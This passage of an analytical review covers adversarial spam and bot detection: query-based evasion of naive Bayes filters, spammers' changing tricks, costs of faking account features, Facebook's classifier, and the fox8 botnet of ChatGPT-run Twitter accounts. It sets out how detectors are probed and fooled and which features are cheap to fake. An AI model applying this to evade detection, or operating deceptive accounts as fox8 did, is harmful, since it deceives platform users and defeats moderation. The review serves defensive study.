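The spammer and the filter then played repeated rounds of the version in which the spammer adds words. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's classifications and disguised the messages to beat that model. The filter then adapted to the disguise. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides' strategies never stabilized, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

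The alternation occurs because added words lose their value and then regain it. Suppose that "syntax" is typical of legitimate messages on the linguistics list. The spammer adds it to every message, so it becomes common in spam, and a model trained on those messages no longer treats it as a sign that a message is legitimate. The spammer then drops it and adds other words. In the next batch of mail, "syntax" again appears mostly in legitimate messages, so it becomes useful to the spammer once more.

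This cycle depends on each new model being trained only on the latest round of mail. A filter trained on older examples as well might have kept treating words that spammers had used before as signs of spam. The spammer also kept assuming that the filter used naive Bayes, even after it had switched to the adversary-aware rule. Dalvi and colleagues defended this simplification by showing that the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the real filter, but a spammer who understood the actual rule might still have found a better response.

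### Learning about a filter from its answers

Real spammers cannot read a filter's log-odds. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore studied a spammer who can only send test messages to an account behind it and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer can guess the filter's features, and starts with one blocked message and one that got through. The spammer then looks for a disguise that takes few changes to the message, which may require much less information than reconstructing the whole filter.

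They considered linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which score a message by a weighted sum of its features. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether the score is above or below the threshold, so most answers reveal little about any single feature. But when a message is close to the threshold, changing one feature can reverse the answer, which shows whether that feature counts for or against the message.

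If features can take any numerical value, the spammer can also measure how much each one must change to alter the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek proved that this recovers the relative weights to any chosen precision, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The easiest disguise then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to the difficulty of changing it.

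The effect of a word is harder to measure because a word is either present or absent. Even deciding whether a word can ever change the filter's decision is intractable in general, like finding the optimal disguise in the 2004 game. But the spammer does not need to know this about every word. If all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is because, if a disguise contains more than twice as many changes as necessary, some unused change must have a greater effect than two of the existing ones combined. A search that keeps replacing two changes with one will therefore always get within that limit.

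Lowd and Meek tested the method in simulation on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and set them to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects mistakes in the users' labels.

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Median number of changes | Median number of queries |
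|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the disguises cost within 17% of the minimum, and none cost more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a word that affected the classification (16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy filter).

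The 2004 model therefore depends less on the spammer's full knowledge of the filter than it first appears, provided that the spammer can send enough test messages. Lowd and Meek suggest in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages through. Against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. A large provider that uses one filter for everybody is thus a more rewarding target than a small one.

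#### Word lists and retraining

*Good Word Attacks* examined an approach that takes less work, in which the spammer finds a list of innocent-looking words once and reuses it in many messages. Using only public collections of text and spam, a spammer could get half of the blocked messages past naive Bayes by adding 112 words to each, and past the maximum entropy filter by adding 149. After sending more than 60,000 test messages, the spammer needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter had missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before the attack, but it was easier to defeat with test messages because it gave some words very large weights, which made those words especially useful to a spammer.

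Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that so many spammers had already padded their messages this way that the padding had become a sign of spam. The first half of the cycle in the 2004 simulation also occurred in real mail.

Against the strongest word lists, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on data that included disguised spam, which they gave extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack.

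Retraining naive Bayes failed in the worked example with bots because the bots had removed the incriminating features altogether. A padded spam message is easier to catch because it still contains the sales pitch, so its score rises again once the filter stops treating the added words as innocent. The email test also favored the filter, since the spammer kept using the same word list after the retraining. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

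*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Bhuthegowda, 2018), a thesis that Lowd supervised, compared training filters on ordinary mail with training them on messages that a simulated spammer had already disguised. The filters that had accumulated disguised examples did best when the spammer removed words, but a filter that accumulated ordinary mail did about as well when the spammer added them. The experiment used random numbers for the costs, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be against real spammers, but it suggests that anticipating the opponent is most useful when the disguise removes evidence.

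### What real spammers changed

Archives of spam can show whether tricks disappeared once filters detected them, and whether they later returned. But some changes in spam had nothing to do with filters, and a word that returns may just reflect what spammers are selling. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked weekly word frequencies in one archive during 2002. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred throughout the year, while the vocabulary of the "Nigerian money" scam surged in a single week and "christmas" near the end of the year.

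Fawcett also described clear cases of evasion, in which spammers broke up telltale words with punctuation or with formatting code that the reader never sees. In response, some filters were made to remove this clutter before analyzing the text and to count it as evidence of spam. Fawcett expected filter developers to put less effort into combining features better and more into generating new ones. The 2004 model cannot represent that response because its set of features is fixed.

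#### Tricks that died out and tricks that persisted

In 2006, Pu and Webb studied how spammers' techniques rose and fell, using the tests in SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up scores from many rules. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that 48% of the 495 techniques Pu and Webb studied died out, 13% persisted and 39% followed a more complicated pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and got 51%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

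The similar figures for extinction are weaker support than they seem. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which counts a technique as extinct even if it was absent throughout. Neither set of percentages shows that filters caused the disappearances.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing the cause in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The new rules in each release became less effective after it came out, except for those in the newest release, which spammers had had little time to respond to. The rules in the January 2007 release were the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

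Some decline was likely in any case, because developers write rules for tricks that are already popular, and a trick at its peak can only become less common. A drop as steep as the one in 2007 looks more like a reaction to filtering, although one large spam operation could have caused it by changing its software for some other reason.

The tricks that disappeared were mostly easy to give up. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to test for them, and invalid dates fell from 23% to 4%. Of the ten persistent techniques Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself, for example with a name typical of a home internet connection. Spammers who sent mail through infected home computers may have found this harder to change than a subject line. Another technique on the list is naming drugs, which spammers who sell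 drugs have good reason to keep doing.

This fits the prediction that operators first change the features that are easiest to change and leave in place giveaways that are hard to remove. One exception is the use of illegal characters in subject lines, which seems easy to avoid but rose from 1% of spam to 5% after the filter began to detect it.

Many spammers did not adapt. About 41% of the messages were what Guerra and colleagues call "classical" spam, which most of the releases detected. Even in 2010, older releases were the best match for about 40% of messages. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used outdated software or still believed in the old methods. Some may have been content to reach people whose mail had little filtering. The model assumes a single, well-informed operator, which fits the spammers who adapted, but a filter built only against them could let older spam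 back in.

#### Did old tricks return?

There is some evidence that spammers returned to old tactics. SpamAssassin's developers regularly deleted old rules, and the 2009 release dropped 253 of the 636 rules in its predecessor. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release matched best began to rise. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the gap and gone back to an earlier tactic, much as the simulated spammer went back to discarded words. They recommend combining old and new filters to close such gaps. But the rise came at the end of their data, so it may have been temporary.

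Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, used a larger version of the same archive and found that the share of spam with embedded web pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, and the share with links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. They did not compare these dates with changes in filters, so the peaks could equally reflect new products or new mailing software.

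Bhuthegowda found that new signs of spam replaced old ones, which did not return. In filters trained on spam from 2000 and 2001, words such as "viagra", "free" and "money" were among the strongest signs of spam. By 2015 and 2016, character encodings and domain names had taken their place. However, all the legitimate mail in that comparison came from the energy company Enron and dated from around 2000, so anything that became common in email later would have looked like spam.

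Together, the archives provide good evidence that spammers abandoned tricks once filters caught them, but only weak evidence that they later returned to those tricks.

### Reputation, authentication and the price of an identity

The archive studies also leave out an important part of spam filtering. Guerra and colleagues switched off every SpamAssassin rule that relied on outside information, such as blacklists of known spam sources, because they could not reconstruct what those lists contained in earlier years. Their results therefore concern message content, while mail providers also look at who sent the message.

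Providers do this with authentication and reputation. Authentication checks whether a message comes from the domain it names. Two standards for this are SPF, in which a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM, in which messages carry a cryptographic signature from the sending domain. Neither check proves that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate its mail. But once a provider knows which domain is responsible for a message, it can give that domain a reputation based on its past mail.

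Hearn's *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) describes how large providers filtered mail at the time. Parecki (2016) quotes passages, apparently from the same account, about a system that first scored the reputation of sending domains and then of other message features, such as the domains a message linked to. Links became a major point of conflict between spammers and providers. Fastmail's *The endless battle against spam* reports that the company's own authentication checks blocked much of the spam that had been getting through, with very few false positives. It adds that spammers already seemed to be working around domain reputation.

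Reputation adds a feature to the 2004 game that the spammer cannot alter by rewriting the message. It also lets the filter take a domain's earlier messages into account, which the 2004 model does not. Once the filter catches one message, every later message from that domain is less likely to pass. A spammer can buy another domain, but must then build up a record for it or pay someone who already has one. Namefi's *The Cat-and-Mouse War of Email Sender Reputation*, a vendor's history of the subject, describes an industry that sells ways to make new domains look established, most of which work only for a while.

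Large webmail services faced a related problem because spammers could open free accounts and benefit from the provider's good reputation. The services responded by raising the price of an account. In another passage that Parecki quotes, the author explains that the major services require phone verification from users who set off an abuse filter. This works because phone numbers cost money, but nearly every genuine user already has one. Under the 2004 model, phone verification is close to an ideal feature because it is expensive for spammers to fake in bulk and causes few false positives.

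In slides from 2012, Google's abuse team reported that phone-verified accounts normally sold for $120 to $150 per thousand, a price at which it considered bulk spam uneconomic. The team dated the end of bulk sign-ups to April 2010. Gmail declared victory over spam the same year, according to *spamfighting vs privacy* (2014), a mail administrator's commentary on Hearn's account.

In August 2025, Levine and other members of a network operators' mailing list were still discussing abuse from trusted services, under the title "Worsening google service reputation and abuse". Google's slides show that when new accounts became too expensive, spammers began to hijack existing ones. Attackers were trying more than a million sets of login details a day and getting into over 100,000 accounts. Each stolen account came with its owner's history and good reputation, which a spammer would otherwise have had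 to buy or build.

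## Twitter and Facebook: what it costs an operator to change each feature

An operator can buy much of what makes a social media account look genuine. Sellers advertise followers, phone verifications and old accounts, often at published prices. These prices help test the two predictions that depend most on costs: that operators change the cheapest features first, and that they stop making changes at some point.

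### The spammers that Twitter detectors missed

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, collected 485,721 Twitter accounts and more than 14 million tweets from them. They checked the links in those tweets against a Google blacklist and opened them in a virtual machine to see whether the pages tampered with the system. In 2,933 accounts, more than 10% of the tweets led to malware or phishing pages. The team read these accounts by hand and confirmed 2,060 as spammers. This definition of a spammer is narrow because it excludes advertisers who post nothing malicious.

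They then rebuilt four published detectors and tested them on the confirmed spammers and 20,000 other accounts. The best detector, which used 62 features, caught 78% of the spammers, and the worst caught 61%. The spammers that escaped were closer to Twitter users in general than to other spammers in follower count, tweet count, and the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

All of these features are easy to change, so the result fits the prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A detector that treats a low follower count as suspicious will tend to miss spammers who have many followers, however they got them, so the missed spammers would look ordinary on these features even if none had tried to evade detection. The individual accounts that Yang and colleagues describe are more persuasive. One spammer posted famous quotations between links to scam sites, and another made the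 same false offer in three different wordings. Neither seems to have gained anything from this except a less suspicious account.

### Putting a price on each feature

To compare features, Yang and colleagues defined the robustness of a feature F as

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

where C(F) is the cost of evading the feature and P(F) is the profit from the spam that evasion makes possible. This resembles the stopping rule in the 2004 game, applied to one feature at a time. If R(F) is negative, evasion pays.

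Spammers follow strangers in bulk to get their attention, but few of those strangers follow back. Twitter limited accounts that followed more than 2,000 others, unless they had enough followers. But eight websites sold followers for between half a cent and five cents each. At the average of those prices, 2,000 followers cost about $49, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' estimate of $50 to get around the limit.

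The share of tweets that contain links is even cheaper to change. If a detector allows malicious links in one tweet out of ten, a spammer who wants to post 100 malicious links must also post 900 harmless tweets, which software can do for almost nothing.

| Feature | Robustness | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets with links or hashtags, repeated wording | Low | Software can add harmless tweets or reword the spam |
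| Number of followers, number of tweets | Low | Both are cheap to increase |
| Speed of following and tweeting | Low | The spammer controls it completely |
| Ratio of accounts followed to followers | Medium | The spammer needs followers in proportion |
| Share of followed accounts that follow back | Medium | Strangers have to cooperate |
| Share of tweets posted by custom software | Medium | Posting through the website takes more work |
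| Account age | High | Nobody can backdate an account |
| Betweenness centrality, clustering | High | They depend on whom other people follow |
| Accounts followed, relative to their median follower count | High | The spammer would have to follow mostly popular accounts |

Clustering measures how many of an account's neighbours are also connected to one another. A person's friends and colleagues often know each other, while the strangers a spammer follows usually don't. Betweenness centrality measures how often the shortest path between two other accounts runs through this one. It tends to be high for spammers because they link people who are otherwise unconnected.

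The last feature in the table is harder to evade because it uses a median instead of an average. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 accounts with 100 followers each. Following one celebrity with 10 million followers raises the average from 100 to about 10,000 but leaves the median at 100. To raise the median, the spammer would need about half of the accounts it follows to be popular, and popular accounts are less likely to be useful targets.

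These ratings are rough judgements. The ratio of accounts followed to followers is rated medium even though an operator could defeat it for $50. The totals also vary. *Die Free or Live Hard?*, an earlier version of the study, reports 14 low, 6 medium and 4 high ratings. The later version reports 16, 4 and 4 in its text but 15, 6 and 4 in its table.

An operator can still evade a feature with a high rating, but doing so is expensive. For example, a spammer can't backdate an account but can buy an old one. Yang and colleagues cite a bid of $1,550 for an account with a steady following of more than 1,390. Buying the same number of followers for a new account would have cost between $7 and $68.

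### How much the new features helped

Yang and colleagues added ten new features, including the network measures, to eight that earlier detectors had used. With the eight old features, a random forest caught 73.7% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the other accounts. With all 18, it caught 84.8% and wrongly flagged 0.4%.

Many spammers had therefore left some giveaways in place, consistent with the prediction that operators stop making changes at some point. However, the four published detectors had not used the new features, and in the 2004 model, operators leave even an easily changed feature alone if the detector ignores it. The test cannot show whether spammers left these giveaways because they were hard to remove or because they had no reason to remove them.

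The gain may also have come largely from features that operators could have changed. The share of tweets posted by custom software, which is rated only medium for robustness, was the most informative of the 18 features on two of three measures. Among the more robust features, betweenness centrality ranked 3rd, 18th and 17th on the three measures, and the feature based on median follower counts ranked 17th, 17th and 16th. Account age did better, ranking 1st, 8th and 7th. A platform that relied only on the most robust features would have lost much of the available evidence.

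In a second test, the detector flagged 70 of 3,500 randomly chosen accounts. On inspection, 37 of them posted spam, 25 were suspicious advertisers and 8 were neither. Yang and colleagues count the first two groups as correct, which makes 89% of the flags right. If only the 37 spammers count, the figure is 53%. The network measures also take a lot of computation, and the team could only approximate them because it had collected just part of Twitter.

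### Estimating costs from spammers' behaviour

Many features have no market price. Liu, Yang and Hu (2018), in *Adversarial Detection with Model Interpretation*, therefore tried to infer costs from what spammers had already done. They compared borderline spammers, about whom a detector is least certain, with more obvious ones. If the borderline spammers are closer to normal users on some feature, the method assumes that the feature is cheap to change:

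cost = 1 / |average for borderline spammers − average for other spammers|

If the borderline spammers are further from normal users, the method treats the cost as infinite.

In data on 41,499 Twitter accounts, the best clue to whether an account was spam was how fast it followed others. On this measure, borderline spammers were about 85% of the way from obvious spammers to normal users. Their follower counts and username lengths were also more normal. But the share of their tweets that were replies was further from normal, which suggests that conversation was too much work for spammers at the time or brought them too little benefit.

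Liu and colleagues then simulated spammers with a limited budget for evasion. In the Twitter data, nearly all of them changed only how fast they followed other accounts, because this was easy to change and the detectors relied on it heavily. In a similar dataset of Yelp reviewers, the simulated spammers made more varied changes, such as posting fewer reviews or posting more slowly. They tended not to change the number of "useful" votes they received from other customers, which a reviewer does not fully control.

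These choices match the prediction about the features that cost least to change, but the simplest version of the simulation is designed to pick the feature with the greatest effect per unit of cost. The cost estimates also share a weakness with the comparison of missed spammers, because following people slowly makes an account more likely to be borderline whether or not its operator slowed it down on purpose. Tracking the same accounts before and after a detector changed would give better evidence.

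The simulation does show why a platform should care about costs. Liu and colleagues trained detectors on artificially disguised spammers, much as Li and Vorobeychik did. On the Twitter data, detectors trained on disguises chosen without regard to differences in cost caught, on average, 43% of the spammers who made the cheapest effective change. Training on disguises chosen with costs in mind raised this to between 74% and 79%. As in the 2004 experiments, the defender had the advantage of knowing exactly which costs the simulated spammers faced.

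### What AI has made cheaper

Yang and colleagues already gave repeated wording a low rating in 2013, when spammers used simple software to swap words for synonyms. Language models have improved the quality of the rewording more than they have lowered its cost, since the posts can now read naturally.

The cost of conversation has probably changed more. The website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the market for fake accounts, cites figures from 2022 and 2023 that put the price of 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments at €10. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like. Both require an account, so the work of writing probably explains part of the difference. A language model can do most of that work, and can also keep up a consistent persona while replying to other people. The reply habits that borderline spammers had not normalised in the 2018 data may now be among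 the cheapest features to change.

But a language model cannot supply a phone number. Many platforms text a code to each new user, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for operators. The index records the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

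| Platform | Average price worldwide | Country | Average price across platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | UK | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | US | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. These rules do little to protect Japanese or Australian users of Facebook, because an operator can register an account in one country and use it in another. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see an account's phone number and therefore its country, so operators need local numbers.

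A code also costs less than a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 21% success rate makes each verified account cost almost five times the price of a code. The University of Cambridge attributes much of the difference between sellers to the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", although The Jerusalem Post points out that an account that passes this check may still be blocked later.

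Operators also seem to pay more when an account is worth more to them. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram, where an operator can use an account from anywhere. The increases fit the prediction that the stopping point moves when passing is worth more, though an unrelated shortage of phone numbers could also raise prices.

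A verification for X costs about as much as the phone-verified accounts that Google considered too expensive for bulk email spam in 2012, yet the trade in fake accounts is thriving. The reason may be how much an account can earn by passing as genuine. An email account that sends bulk spam earns little before the provider closes it, whereas a social media account that can hold conversations for months may earn far more. AI could therefore make more accounts worth disguising even if the price of a phone number never falls.

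The effect on network features is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues gave clustering a high rating because they assumed that spammers follow strangers blindly. An AI-operated account that took part in a community's discussions might attract followers who know one another, and so look like an ordinary member. This would take time, and real members would still have to choose to follow it, but the operator would no longer need to pay a person to write its posts.

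### How Facebook judges accounts by their connections

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification relies on features that are hard for an operator to change. It ignores the account's own features and uses only those of its connections. An operator can decide how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system also looks at friends of friends, over whom the operator has even less influence. To limit computation, it uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature, drawing a new random sample every time it checks the account.

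Xu and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, half of them abusive. With the threshold set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, it caught 50% of the abusive accounts. A more conventional model, which used about 100 features of the account's own behaviour, could not reach that precision at any threshold. The two models also differed in design and training data, so their features may not explain all of the difference in performance.

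If the 95% refers to this even split, it would not apply to Facebook as a whole. With the same error rates and 5% of accounts abusive, only about half of the flags would be correct. Facebook evidently used a stricter threshold, because reviewers found that at least 97% of the flags were correct throughout a month of normal operation. During that month, the system reduced the estimated share of abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8%, removing about 27% of those that other defences had missed.

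The system did much better on a random sample of all accounts, including those Facebook's other systems had caught. It found 98% of the abusive accounts, again with 95% of its flags correct. As with email, a large share of the abuse seems to come from operators who make little effort to hide, and accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the harder cases.

During the month, there was no noticeable drop in the precision of the flags or in the share of caught accounts that the system found. Facebook had previously seen operators adapt to new detectors within hours, but it had no reports of this for more than two years after it deployed the system. This is better evidence than the Twitter study that operators eventually stop adapting, because Facebook was penalising these features, which gave operators a reason to change them. However, Facebook retrained the system regularly, which could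 have offset some evasion, and its reviewers could not count abusive accounts that they mistook for real ones. The study also dates from 2021, before operators had access to today's language models.

Xu and colleagues describe the usual contest much as the 2004 model does, with attackers trying new variations until one works or the cost becomes too high. They add that if Facebook tests a new detector on a small group of accounts, the attackers lose too little to bother reacting, so the detector looks effective. Its performance then declines after the full launch. A successful trial may therefore show only how well a detector that doesn't account for attackers' reactions works before they react.

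Operators could try to control an account's surroundings by creating a network of fake friends. Xu and colleagues argue that an isolated network would look suspicious, while a network with links to real users would add features the operator does not control. They acknowledge that the system has less information when an account has few connections or is rarely active, though such accounts also do less harm. The neural network also makes it hard to explain why the system flagged an account.

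### Speed and secrecy

An earlier Facebook system tried to make evasion expensive in other ways. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described it in 2011, when it was making 25 billion checks a day. Naive Bayes was one of its classifiers, and the paper cites the 2004 study. Stein and his co-authors divide each contest into a cycle of four phases:

1. Attack: the attacker operates freely because Facebook has not noticed yet.
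2. Detect: Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response.
3. Defense: the response works, and the attacker has not yet realised.
4. Mutate: the attacker has realised and is looking for a way round it.

Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, while the attacker tries to do the opposite. If Facebook succeeds, each new disguise takes more work to develop and works for less time, until the attack is no longer profitable.

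Stein and colleagues were willing to give up some accuracy to shorten the early phases. They preferred a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. The 2004 model doesn't include this choice, because its players take turns and a delay does no harm. Responding quickly also reduces the value of passing, since a fake account that lasts an hour earns less than one that lasts a month. According to slides by Xu and colleagues, Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration.

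Facebook tried to lengthen the Mutate phase by choosing features that were hard for attackers to change. In one example, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, code and images, and began to use other channels. Facebook then turned to IP addresses, among other features, and the phishers had to route their traffic through networks of infected computers and proxies around the world. As the model predicts, they changed the text first and made the harder change only when they had to. This is the defender's own account of a single case, but it shows the order of the changes, which the Twitter studies could not.

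To lengthen the Defense phase, Facebook hid its blocking from suspected phishers. The sender could still see a blocked message, but the intended victim could not. This makes it harder to learn about a detector by sending test messages, as the spammers in Lowd and Meek's study did, because the sender can't reliably tell whether a message was blocked.

### Wrongful bans

Secrecy also affects innocent users, who may not learn which rule they are accused of breaking. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC, describes a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September 2026. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule the account had broken. In July, Constantin summarised similar cases from the New York Times, including that of a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers and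 lost their accounts over an accusation of fraud. A week after they appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not request another review. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

Features that are hard to fake can harm the people whose accounts have them. The organiser of JuneteenthNY, a group she had run for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. As with stolen email accounts, the thief gains the owner's good reputation, and any ban falls on the owner. The more weight a detector gives to such features, the more an established account is worth stealing. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's own AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

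Meta denies that AI is worse than people at this work. According to a spokesman, the company's new tools find 10% more violations than its human reviewers and make 13% fewer mistakes. He also said older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times raised with the company. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, specifies that the older tools also used AI. The five cases therefore concern automated moderation, but they are not evidence against the new tools.

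Meta's figures are hard to interpret without the underlying error rate. If human staff were wrong 9% of the time, for example, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of about 7.8%. The press reports describe individual mistakes but cannot show how common they are. Many of the reported cases also involve rules on fraud or harmful content, so they are little help in estimating how often Meta mistakes a person for a bot.

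The complaints have continued. Bell reported in June that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had "due process concerns" about account bans (*Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, 2026). Wallace reported in November that Meta had restricted the No Kings coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula (*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, 2026). Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

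Appeals affect how much harm a false positive does, so they matter for detection as well as fairness. When Xu and colleagues described Facebook's system in 2021, human reviewers investigated users' appeals, and their decisions became training data. In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in both bans and appeals. If similar models make both decisions, appeals are likely to repeat the mistakes made in the original bans, and more wrongful bans will become permanent. A platform that took this harm seriously would have to raise its threshold for banning accounts and let more disguised accounts through. If appeals were quick and reliable, it could act on weaker evidence, because people banned by mistake would soon get their accounts back.

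## The fox8 botnet and the Reddit experiment: AI accounts found without a detector

In early 2023, some Twitter accounts began to post the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT used when it refused a request. Yang and Menczer, of the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University, got the idea of searching for it from two Twitter users. They collected every matching tweet from October 2022 to late April 2023, a total of 12,226 from 9,112 accounts.

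Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. The rest looked like bots, and several linked to the same three websites. These sites posed as news outlets, took their articles from established publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the sites and called the group fox8, after one of them.

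### What gave the accounts away

Individually, the accounts looked fairly ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and they had 74 followers on average. They mixed original tweets, replies and reposts, and some posted selfies taken from other people's pages. Many of their posts promoted cryptocurrency, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites. Yang and Menczer thought that even an expert looking at a single account would struggle to tell that it was a bot.

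The fox8 accounts were easier to recognise as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet and was followed by about 14, with little variation between accounts. Follower counts vary much more among real users. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts from a comparison group that had posted the same phrase.

An operator's accounts can easily gain followers by following one another, and this supplied nearly a fifth of the average fox8 account's followers. But it also created a dense cluster that a detector can find by comparing accounts. Yang and Menczer already knew which accounts to look at, and they did not test whether a search for such clusters would have picked out fox8 from the rest of Twitter.

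### Botometer and the text detectors

Botometer scores an account from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and connections. With the threshold at 2.5, Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out.

Yang and Menczer then tried two detectors of AI-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals, which had almost certainly come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's classifier also failed when they joined all of an account's tweets into one text. It did better when they averaged its scores for individual tweets. The fox8 accounts then averaged 57.7 out of 100, compared with 48.6 for 1,140 human accounts from older research datasets.

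The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of bots that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the accounts in this test were bots and a detector that flagged every account would have scored 0.67. The detector's scores for people were much more spread out than its scores for bots. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the detector caught about 97% of the bots but also flagged about 34% of the people, which matches the F1 of 0.84. At those rates, if 5% of accounts were AI-operated, only about 13% of the accounts it flagged would be AI-operated.

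The detector did no better on ordinary accounts. Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts that had posted in English, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand. Only a few looked suspicious, and the researchers could not confirm that a language model had written the posts on those. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, higher than the average fox8 account.

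### A collapse without an opponent

Botometer's failure resembles the collapse described in the first prediction, but there is no evidence that the operator of fox8 had studied Botometer. The operator had little reason to, because Botometer was an outside research tool and only Twitter decided which accounts to suspend.

A more likely explanation is that a language model let the bots write varied, fluent tweets and hold conversations, which few bots in Botometer's training data could do. In the game's terms, P(x | malicious) had changed. But an operator would want better text even without a detector, because people are more likely to read it. Botometer's failure was therefore probably a case of distribution shift, which on its own is not evidence for the game-theoretic model.

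The claim that the language model helped the fox8 accounts evade Botometer is partly an inference. Botometer uses profiles and connections as well as text, and the accounts were old and had plausible profiles, so they might have evaded it even with cruder text. Nobody has tested the same accounts without the language model.

The refusals don't settle the question either. They suggest carelessness, because the operator could have removed them with almost no effort, but the game also predicts that operators will leave even an easily removed giveaway in place if no detector penalises it. The stolen selfies were clearly meant to deceive someone, but that may have been human readers rather than a detector. Yang and Menczer had only one snapshot, so they could not see whether the accounts had changed in response to a detector.

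An adversary-aware detector might not have helped, because its designers would have had to foresee how cheap fluent text was about to become.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

In a later case on Reddit, AI-operated accounts became known because their operators confessed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/changemyview, a forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

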